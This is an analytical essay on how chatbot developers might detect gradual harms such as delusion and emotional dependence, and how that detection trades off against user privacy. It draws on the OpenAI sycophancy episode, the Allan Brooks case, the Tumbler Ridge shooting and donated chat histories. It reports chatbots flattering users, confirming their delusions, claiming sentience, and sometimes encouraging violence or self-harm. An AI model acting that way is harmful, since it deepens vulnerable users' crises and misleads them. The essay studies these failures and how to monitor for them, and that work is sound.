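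The measure could still reveal a pattern, because 4.4 million false alarms a month would vary randomly by only about 2,100, and 200,000 extra cases would stand out if the rate of false alarms stayed the same. But a new classifier, a holiday season or a change in who uses the chatbot could easily move that rate by 5%, which would look like 200,000 extra cases. The developer would have to run the old classifier alongside the new one for a while and compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

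A signal this weak could justify only a mild response when the aim is to help one user. The chatbot might ask Owen what would prove his theory wrong, or how his sister is. Even that depends on the stored answers, which in Europe would probably count as health data and require his explicit consent.

If the developer starts recording sleep in June, it has no answers from January for comparison. It could keep the text longer inside an enclave, or accept that each new question will take a few months to become useful.

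To look for harms that nobody has defined, the developer could have a model summarise how each consenting user had changed over several months, then cluster those summaries instead of summaries of single conversations. Owen's summary might describe a user who became certain of a scientific theory and stopped mentioning other people. Thousands of similar summaries would form a cluster, but minimum group sizes would still hide the first few dozen cases.

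Someone would then have to find out what the cluster meant. The chatbot could invite users in the cluster to share their chats with a researcher, and staff would learn the identities only of those who agreed. Allan Brooks gave that kind of permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) went through more than a million words of Brooks's conversation and found that ChatGPT had treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. A monthly count could have included Brooks, but it would not have shown what ChatGPT was treating as evidence.

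## What closer monitoring costs users

A private measure of change would leave a record of when Owen stopped mentioning other people. He might object to that record even if no employee ever opened it, and such objections are the main reason for the privacy limits. He might also write differently if he knew about the record, which could make the monitoring less effective.

Monitoring has four parts, each with its own cost.

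- Storing conversations creates something that a thief can steal and a court can demand.
- Linking them reveals facts that no single conversation contains. Owen has told nobody that he is withdrawing from his family, so software that detects it knows something he has not said and may not have noticed.
- Reading them exposes the user to a stranger, and people who expect a stranger may write less.
- Acting on them, by closing an account or calling a relative or the police, can hurt someone who was never in danger.

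The measures described so far combine these parts differently.

| Measure | Extra storage | Links conversations | A person reads them | Acts on one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate analysis, in ordinary use | None | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Project Lily | None | Slightly, through a summary of the user's memories | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's safety summaries | A short note | Yes | No | Changes the chatbot's replies |
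| Anthropic's storage rule for its strongest models | 30 days of text | Yes | In defined circumstances | Possibly, after an investigation |
| Referral to the police | None | Often | Yes | Yes |

### Do people confide less when they expect a reader?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid saying or looking up something lawful because they expect somebody to observe or record it. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had an animated on-screen interviewer ask 239 adults personal questions. Some participants believed a person was operating the interviewer, and others believed it was fully automatic. Those who thought no person was involved reported less fear of disclosure and made less effort to give a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. But an operator who listens and responds is more intrusive than a contractor who reads a chat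 with no name attached days later, so the effect on chatbot users may be weaker.

A stored record seems to matter less. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to 63 of them as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation, and to the other 64 as a companion that would remember it. One conversation was about loneliness and relationships and the other was about hobbies.

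When discussing loneliness, participants rated their comfort in disclosing at 5.98 out of 7 with the chatbot without memory and 5.53 with the one that remembered. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.86 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The gap came mainly from people who had to discuss loneliness in the first conversation. Participants did not rate themselves as significantly less honest with the chatbot that remembered, and their answers to it were not significantly shorter (73 words on average, compared with 86). A few said they kept their replies vague or left out names.

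The two chatbots differed in persona as well as memory, since one called itself a stranger and the other a companion. Participants who began with hobbies had a stronger wish to continue with the chatbot that remembered. The researchers logged every message in both groups but did not read them, so the experiment measured what people believed about the record, not the record itself.

Behaviour outside the laboratory shows little sign of a large effect. Most of the Americans who told Elon University researchers they used chatbots for personal purposes had little trust that their chats were private, but many confided anyway. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger when OpenAI disclosed its police referrals in August 2025. ChatGPT still grew from 800 million weekly users that October to 900 million in 2026.

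That growth shows only that most users stayed. If everyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania had left, the total would barely have changed. Mehta argues that even published summaries of groups could deter people from asking about domestic violence, immigration problems, misconduct at work or their sexuality in a hostile country. This is plausible, since these people have the most to lose from exposure, but Mehta provides no measurement of the effect.

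### How monitoring can weaken its own signal

The best evidence that people hide distress when they are observed comes from the United States Army, which screens soldiers returning from combat for mental health problems using forms that carry their names. Warner and colleagues (2011) invited 2,500 soldiers from one infantry brigade to complete a similar questionnaire anonymously, and 1,712 did. *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* reports rates of depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as high as in the official screening. Of the soldiers who showed signs of depression or post-traumatic stress on the anonymous form, 20% said they had been uncomfortable answering the official one honestly.

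A gap that large could cancel the benefit of a better detector. Suppose a developer's present system catches 40% of affected users, and a closer one would catch 80% of those who keep writing openly and none of the rest. If half of the affected users become guarded or leave, the new system also catches 40%. If three quarters do, it catches 20%. The new system catches more people only if the share who become guarded or leave is below 1 − (old detection rate ÷ new detection rate), which is 50% in this example.

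If closer monitoring made users more guarded, the developer might not notice, because fewer flags would look like fewer people in trouble. The developer could also mistake users' caution for the harm itself. If users stopped naming their relatives because they thought someone was reading, a measure of change would show that they had stopped mentioning other people.

The comparison with soldiers probably overstates the danger for most kinds of chatbot monitoring. A soldier who admits to suicidal thoughts on a named form may fear for his career or his next posting, whereas a user whose conversation only adds one to a noisy count faces no consequence. The evidence supports a strong chilling effect when people expect someone to act on what they say, but at most a modest one when their words are only stored or scanned by an unseen classifier. Any estimate of how many people would move to a service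 with no monitoring, such as a model on their own computer, is a guess.

Keeping the monitoring secret would avoid the effect only until somebody revealed it. It would also breach European law, which requires a company to tell people how it uses their data.

### Leaks and lawsuits

Storing conversations puts users at risk even if nobody at the developer misuses the text. A hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients, including therapists' notes, from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. In October 2020 he emailed patients and demanded €200 in bitcoin to keep their notes off the internet. A chatbot's records could be more revealing than a therapist's notes because they contain everything the user typed.

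Linking a user's conversations makes a leak more harmful. In 2006 AOL, an internet company, published about 20 million searches by 650,000 customers for researchers to study. It had replaced each customer's name with a number, which still linked that person's searches. Within days, New York Times reporters had identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches, though no single search would have been enough to identify her. A developer can link conversations with less risk if it stores only a classifier's yes-or-no answers, since a thief would learn little from a list showing when user 4,417 had mentioned another person.

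Courts can also order companies to hand over stored conversations. In November 2025, in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, and the users who wrote them had no part in the dispute. The court limited who could see the logs, so the likely harm to any one user is small, but OpenAI could not have handed over conversations it had already deleted.

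A developer that kept ordinary conversations for longer in order to detect slow harm would therefore also be keeping them for future litigants.

### When someone acts on a false alarm

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed an infection on his toddler's groin because a nurse asked for photos before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to his Google account. Google's software flagged one as possible child abuse, and the company closed the account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photos, and concluded he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore his account, and he lost years of email and family photos along with his phone number.

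Google had good reason to look for such images, and its system included human reviewers, but they didn't know that the nurse had requested the images. Software could make the same kind of mistake by flagging a doctoral student as deluded, and the student might never learn why a relative or the police had called.

According to SeekYourSounds, OpenAI says it avoids enforcing its policies too broadly because the consequences, such as police arriving at a user's home, can be distressing. Storyboard18 mentions a related fear of swatting, in which someone makes a false report to send armed officers to an innocent person's address.

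Monitoring public text can cause the same trouble, as Samaritans, a British charity that runs a confidential helpline, discovered in 2014. On 29 October it launched Samaritans Radar, a tool for Twitter. Once a person switched it on, it scanned the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the follower a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond, without telling the tweet's author.

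The tweets were already public, so followers could have found them without Samaritans' tool. Critics objected to its email alerts, which a stalker or an abusive former partner could use to learn when the target was at a low point. Some people with mental health problems said they would stop tweeting about how they felt, which would have cut them off from friends who were helping them. More than 1,000 people signed a petition against the tool, and the data-protection regulator began making enquiries. Samaritans suspended it after nine days, too soon to show whether people would really stop tweeting about their feelings, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

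Samaritans had let the follower choose whom to watch, but an alert causes fewer of these problems if the person at risk chooses who receives it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) announced a feature that lets an adult name a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if the user seems to need support. Owen might have named his sister in week one but would have been less likely to by week ten, so a developer would have to ask people while they are well.

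### The argument for a legal privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues for a legal privilege for conversations with AI, partly because of the risk of litigation. On a podcast in July 2025, he said that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and that OpenAI could have to produce those conversations in a lawsuit. A privilege like the one for conversations with a doctor or lawyer would keep them out of court, even where they might be useful evidence.

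When the United States Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996, it gave the classic justification that patients would otherwise say less, and much of the evidence that litigants hoped to obtain would never exist. If that is right, the privilege deprives courts of little evidence that they would otherwise have had. The reasoning is weaker for chatbots, since people already confide in them without a privilege, but people could confide less once they see conversations like their own read out in court.

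A privilege restricts disclosure to others, but the doctor can still listen, take notes and compare this month's visit with the last. A doctor who had seen Owen every week would be expected to notice the change in him. So the analogy supports Altman's case against handing conversations to litigants, but gives little support to limits on reviewing them with the developer's own software. If anything, a privilege would remove one of the main drawbacks of storing conversations long enough to detect slow harm.

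Doctors also face constraints that chatbot developers mostly don't, including a duty of care to the patient and the possible loss of their licence. But medical confidentiality has limits. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which may mean warning the victim or the police. Many other states have adopted some version of this rule. Storyboard18 observes that OpenAI's referrals to the police are in tension with Altman's remarks about privacy, but a doctor's privilege has long had a similar exception, and the harder problem is deciding when it applies.

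### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

The suspect in a Canadian shooting had described scenarios of gun violence over several days in June 2025, setting off automated alerts, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. A group of OpenAI staff debated whether to notify the police (Mother Jones, 2026). The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm.

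OpenAI had therefore stored her messages, flagged them and had people read them. The remaining decision was whether to act on them, so weaker limits on reading or storage would have made no difference. A referral to police might not have prevented the attack. Local police already knew her, had visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they judged her, or it might have added little to what they knew.

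OpenAI also failed to detect the second account she opened after the ban until her name became public, although it had a system for spotting banned users who return. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist Mark Follman reviewed large parts of her history. He found that the accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious, and that she used ChatGPT on the day of the attack. OpenAI has not answered his question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account. To connect two accounts reliably, a developer has to know who is behind each one, for instance from a phone number or a device, and this makes anonymous use harder for everyone.

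Altman apologised, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The province is also suing (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have warned the police when it closed the first account. Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said that internal review was not enough when public safety was at stake. He also asked OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026).

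Other Canadians warned against a rushed law. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, law professor Michael Geist says people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. Sociologist Mike Zajko adds that companies like OpenAI already hold a lot of sensitive information and decide for themselves what to do with it. A duty to share it with the police would make that worse.

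Geist's comparison leaves out that an email provider carries messages between people, while a chatbot writes half of the conversation. A developer that examines its chatbot's replies is therefore partly inspecting its own product. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating this side of the case, including whether ChatGPT's use of personal information in its replies could influence behaviour. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

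### What OpenAI changed

Most of OpenAI's changes concern when it acts. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that a referral no longer depends on the user discussing a target, a method and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. She wrote that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon replied he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

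By April, OpenAI said that trained staff review flagged text together with the surrounding conversation and patterns in the user's behaviour over time. At the end of October, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with people who seem persistently preoccupied with violence, and that it might temporarily suspend those who keep returning to the subject. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that parents will be told if their teenager is suspended. A suspension may stop the chatbot from reinforcing an obsession, but it also leaves the developer unable to monitor the user, as the ban did in June 2025.

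OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no earlier figure. The total also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, so readers can't use it to weigh lives saved against police visits to innocent people. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

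At least one referral looks justified. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. He moved from jealousy to threats to kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May, as IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) recounts. An officer who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The woman had also saved many harassing messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other charges, and received eight years' probation.

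Even in that case, the text was uncertain evidence. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, he had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. The police could check his story against the woman's account and her saved messages. A developer that suspected a slow decline like Owen's would have no threat to report and no victim to ask, and only Owen could confirm its suspicion.

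## Whether privacy caused the late discovery of 2025

In the Florida and Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI's staff had found the messages and had to decide what to do about them. But when users developed delusions and dependence in 2025, the company went for months without knowing how many were affected. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives the fullest account of that period. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

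### What OpenAI knew, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | OpenAI staff argue about users' attachment to Replika, a companion chatbot then running on OpenAI's technology |
| Autumn 2024 | OpenAI and MIT study how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being |
| March 2025 | Executives receive puzzling emails from users; late in the month, OpenAI releases an update known internally as GG |
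| 25 April | OpenAI releases a more flattering update, HH |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and return to GG |
| 6–24 May | Allan Brooks comes to believe he has made a mathematical discovery, then realises he hasn't and complains to OpenAI |
| June | The New York Times reports on users' delusions; OpenAI's head of safety systems tells staff about work to protect vulnerable users |
| August | GPT-5, which flatters less, becomes the default model; on 26 August OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
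| 27 October | OpenAI publishes its first estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or emotional reliance |

The people who emailed in March wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them, and they did not mean this as a complaint. Sam Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails put the behaviour "on our radar" as something new.

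The April update went wrong much more visibly. OpenAI had tried several versions of the model on some of its users, who preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it each day. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users complained immediately, and within two days the company decided to withdraw it. Staff found that, in training, they had given too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI had no finished test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

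Users noticed the flattery quickly because a single reply could show it, and they could post that reply online. Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those updates included GG, the version OpenAI went back to. Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi nine days after OpenAI decided to withdraw HH.

There were also signs of trouble outside the company. In March a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son, who had had a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts hers among seven complaints to the agency about chatbots and delusions or paranoia. It isn't clear when OpenAI learned of them. The New York Times article in June, summarised in Longreads (2025), described a man with no history of such illness who was told by ChatGPT that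 the world was built to contain him. By 5 August, Time (2025) was writing about a growing number of reports that long chatbot use may trigger or worsen psychotic symptoms. Three weeks later, Psychiatric Times (2025) welcomed OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT had been "too agreeable" but doubted the company's sincerity.

The length of the detection lag depends on when the harm became common, which nobody knows. The June presentation came about three months after the March emails, and the October estimates came about seven months after them. If the March and April updates caused most of the cases, OpenAI got its first warning very early and was slow to measure the harm that followed. But if many users had been in trouble since 2024, the lag before the March emails may be longer than the lag after them.

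### What happened when Allan Brooks complained

Brooks stopped believing in his discovery on 24 May, after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him that the chance of it being real was close to zero. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that he sent OpenAI a formal complaint and received several automatic responses. Then a support employee replied, acknowledging the psychological impact on him and "a critical failure in the safeguards". The email seemed to come from a person, though it was signed without a surname.

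Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who analysed Brooks's transcript, told Nolan that Brooks had written to support repeatedly, describing the harm in detail and including excerpts, and that most of the replies were generic or irrelevant. Some advised Brooks on his personalisation settings. Adler found no sign that support had passed the case to the Trust & Safety team.

Brooks had told OpenAI almost everything that privacy limits could have kept it from learning. He had identified himself, quoted the conversation and explained how it had affected him, and the company could have asked his permission to read the rest. OpenAI still does not seem to have acted on his complaint.

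The support department of a service with hundreds of millions of users receives a great many complaints, and it would have to sort them into categories before anyone could notice that one kind was increasing. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania wrote to OpenAI. That would be 560 messages, enough to show a pattern, but employees could easily miss it if each message went to a different person and nobody counted them.

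Most affected users would not complain while they were still deluded. Brooks complained only after he stopped believing ChatGPT, whereas the people who emailed Altman in March were delighted with it. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to compare the two kinds of message to see that they were about the same problem.

### Could OpenAI not read the chats, or had it not kept them?

Four causes could have made OpenAI slow to recognise the harm: its staff could not read the chats, the company had not kept them, it had not linked them to one another, or nobody had asked whether users were losing touch with reality. A cause is binding if removing it alone would have led OpenAI to recognise the harm sooner.

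The most convincing evidence that privacy caused the late discovery would be a record of an employee who was refused permission, on privacy grounds, to search chats for signs of distress. A search that began only after OpenAI had loosened its privacy rules would also be good evidence. No one has published evidence of either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had an investigations team that looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but it was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

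OpenAI did have software that recognised talk of suicide. Its classifiers could block a harmful reply, and Adam Raine's parents allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages. But apparently no one at the company used such tools to look for users in trouble.

By November 2025 OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Neither its August post nor its October post mentions changing its privacy rules to allow this. In August OpenAI cited privacy only as its reason for not reporting self-harm cases to the police. It did not say that a privacy rule had kept it from reading conversations. This is some evidence that no rule had, because a company facing a wrongful-death lawsuit would have had good reason to mention one.

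OpenAI's lawyers may have worried about classifying users by their mental health, especially in Europe, but that would not explain why the company didn't search chats from countries where the legal risk was lower.

Finding these harms didn't always require reading the chats either. Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had been tracking how often people used the service since early 2023, so a list of the heaviest users might have included him. Without access to OpenAI's systems, reporters at The New York Times relied on people willing to talk to them and found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

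The case that limits on retention caused the late discovery is weaker still. It would need an example of an investigator who looked for affected users' earlier chats and found that OpenAI had deleted them. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI kept such chats. Moore and colleagues obtained dated chat histories from 11 people who had come to harm, and each history covered between 346 and 1,006 days. Users generally produce such files with ChatGPT's export function, which can include only what OpenAI still has, so the company must have been holding about a year or more of chats for each person.

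People who had deleted their chats could not have donated them, so these files don't show how many affected users left no record. From mid-May, though, the court order in The New York Times's lawsuit required OpenAI to preserve even deleted chats, and this did not speed up discovery of the harms.

### Was the failure to link chats the cause?

Two findings together would show that limits on linking a user's conversations delayed the discovery: that a group of affected users had conversations that all looked ordinary when read separately, and that OpenAI tried and failed to find these users by examining one conversation at a time.

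OpenAI doesn't appear to have made such an attempt before the summer, though its study with MIT had shown that it could link conversations when it wanted to.

Finding Brooks would not have required linking conversations either. In his first long conversation about pi he asked, "Do I sound crazy, or like someone who is delusional?" He kept asking the same thing over the next three weeks, so a simple text search would have found him, though it would also have returned many people who were joking. Adler's test of OpenAI's classifiers also needed only one conversation, which had more than 200 messages.

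Brooks may be a misleading example, however. Journalists and support groups hear about people whose delusions became obvious, often because they contacted the authorities or went to hospital. A man like Owen, whose sixty conversations all look ordinary, would be missing from both their accounts and OpenAI's October estimates. The lack of linking between conversations therefore did not delay discovery of the known cases, but it may still hide a larger number of less obvious ones. Nobody outside the developers has the data to find out.

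### Had anyone asked?

If the discovery came late mainly because no one had asked about cumulative harms, OpenAI would have had the data and tools but not searched, and would have found an answer fairly soon after it looked. The record fits this well. After GPT-5 came out in August, the safety systems team analysed a sample of conversations, and by 27 October the company had its figures for psychosis, mania and emotional attachment.

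The work might have taken longer than that suggests. OpenAI says it defines a problem before measuring it, and more than 170 clinicians helped with its research over several months. If it had begun in March, it might have had rough figures by the summer. This timing is a guess, but the published method doesn't depend on anything that first became available in August.

OpenAI analyzed its data for other purposes. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot raises that share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, said in the June article, quoted by Longreads, that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user". The incentive remained after the harms were discovered. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a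 memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Still, at least one person at OpenAI had thought about the danger. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

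The research with MIT also came close. Phang and colleagues analysed real traffic and ran a 28-day experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Longer use was associated with worse well-being, although this doesn't show which caused the other. One of the researchers compared the project to going into the darkness to see what was there, because OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment. So staff had asked about dependence and flattery, but they hadn't asked the people who could search conversations to look for users in distress.

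This explanation has the best support of the four, but much of that support comes from one newspaper investigation. The reporters don't name a source for their statement about the investigations team, and they don't explain why the team hadn't been told to look for distress. Lack of staff, lack of interest and unease about prying are all possible reasons.

Privacy could also have delayed the discovery indirectly, if unease about prying kept employees from reading ordinary chats. Employees who rarely read them are less likely to come across a strange one and wonder how many others there are. This could account for some of the delay before March 2025. It is a much less persuasive explanation for the delay after that, because users had written to the chief executive describing the strange conversations, and by June anyone at the company could read about them in the newspaper.

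### Anthropic's different record

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic said they analysed single transcripts because of privacy restrictions, which is direct evidence that privacy limited their research. There is no such evidence for OpenAI. The limit did not stop Sharma and colleagues from recognising the problem, because they found conversations in which the chatbot confirmed users' delusions without having to link transcripts.

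That shows that privacy limited what Anthropic's researchers could learn, but it doesn't show when the company first noticed the harms. There is no published account of what Anthropic's executives heard from users in the spring of 2025, as there is for OpenAI. Michigan Public (2026) does report that members of a support group for people harmed by chatbots described unsettling encounters with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT.

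### What nineteen donated histories contained

Without privacy limits, researchers could read everything an affected user had written. Moore and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, did roughly this with the chat logs of 19 people. They recruited some through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and others through the Human Line Project, the support group. All the participants, or their families, reported psychological harm. One participant had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

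The team reviewed all the transcripts and drew up a list of 53 things to look for, which they called codes and later reduced to 28. Some codes cover what the user does, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or treating the chatbot as a person. Others cover what the chatbot does, such as claiming to have feelings or telling the user that their ideas are of historic importance.

The researchers had more than 390,000 messages to label, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. It read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about self-harm and violence required at least 9.

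The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. When either of them expressed such interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Affection may keep people talking, or people who would talk for hours anyway may be more likely to become affectionate.

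Two of the researchers checked every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent. The chatbot sometimes did more than one of the things in the table, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
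| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The last figure is uncertain because the paper also gives it as 17%. Even by the lower figure, the chatbot encouraged violence about as often as it discouraged it.

The other percentages are less reliable because nobody checked every message behind them. On a sample of 560 messages, the researchers agreed with the model's labels 77.9% of the time. The model had marked half of those messages as matches, and the researchers drew the other half at random. In the random half, the model marked 49 matches and a majority of the researchers marked 25. If that ratio held throughout, the model would have overstated how often the codes appeared by about a factor of two on average, though its accuracy varied greatly between codes. Two participants also account for 48% of the messages, so totals for the whole collection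 largely describe those two people.

### What only the full history showed

Several participants' stories make sense only when read from beginning to end. One person was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a character the chatbot was playing, and fell in love after it wrote love letters as that character. Another began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. Someone who read only the early conversations would have seen work on a screenplay and questions about a career.

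In the most telling example, a participant asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted the text into many new conversations, revising it along the way. Any one of these conversations might have looked like the start of a role-play, but someone reading the whole history could see that the person was trying to keep a particular companion alive. Other participants invented rituals and coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. The researchers thought that fear of losing it contributed to some users' delusions about the companies that made it.

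The automated labels could not have revealed any of this, because the model was given no more than four messages at a time. People found it by reading entire histories with a question in mind. Full access was therefore very useful, but only when someone read this way, and at that pace a team can cover only a few dozen people.

Hindsight is also a risk here. A reader who knows that a story ends with a wedding to a chatbot will notice early remarks that would otherwise seem unimportant. To find out which early signs predict harm, researchers would have to read the histories of harmed users alongside those of equally heavy users who were fine, without knowing which were which. Moore and colleagues had no such comparison group, and they say their codes should not be used to tell delusional logs from others.

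Five of the 19 logs contained only one conversation, so they could not show anything that built up across several. Delusional thinking appears in every log because the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of it. They also excluded logs in languages other than English.

### Why donated logs arrive late

Before donating chat logs, a person has usually stopped believing what the chatbot told them, connected their trouble with the chatbot, found someone who wants the logs, and felt able to hand them over. Each step takes time and excludes some people from the sample.

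Ars Technica (2026) reports that Michael Lines, who says ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania and a suicide attempt, needed six months before he was ready to look at his logs. The Rainforest Journalism Fund interviewed a man called Jim, who had a psychotic episode and then told the mental health worker helping him recover what he had read about chatbots. A professional confirmed that his experience matched other cases only after he raised it.

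The organisations that collect logs also had to form first. Human Line co-founder Étienne Brisson found Brooks through a Reddit post. Their community had about 60 members within two months and more than 200 by January 2026, according to Milton. Although Brooks was unusually quick and open, Adler's analysis of his transcript appeared more than four months after his delusion ended. Moore and colleagues published their analysis in March 2026, almost ten months after the delusion ended and five months after OpenAI's own estimates.

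Donated conversations also tend to come from cases where somebody has recognised the harm. They leave out users who are still deluded, users who are too ashamed to donate, and users who drifted away from their friends without considering the chatbot as a cause. Nineteen histories of acknowledged harm can show how a decline may unfold, but not how common such declines are or how many people wrote similar things and were well.

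Moore and colleagues want developers to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases where usage looked worrying but no one reported being hurt. This would help with the missing comparison, but developers would still choose which cases looked worrying. Developers could instead ask a random sample of heavy users to let researchers read their histories. Some would refuse, perhaps including those in the most trouble, but researchers would not have to wait for the others to realise they had been harmed.
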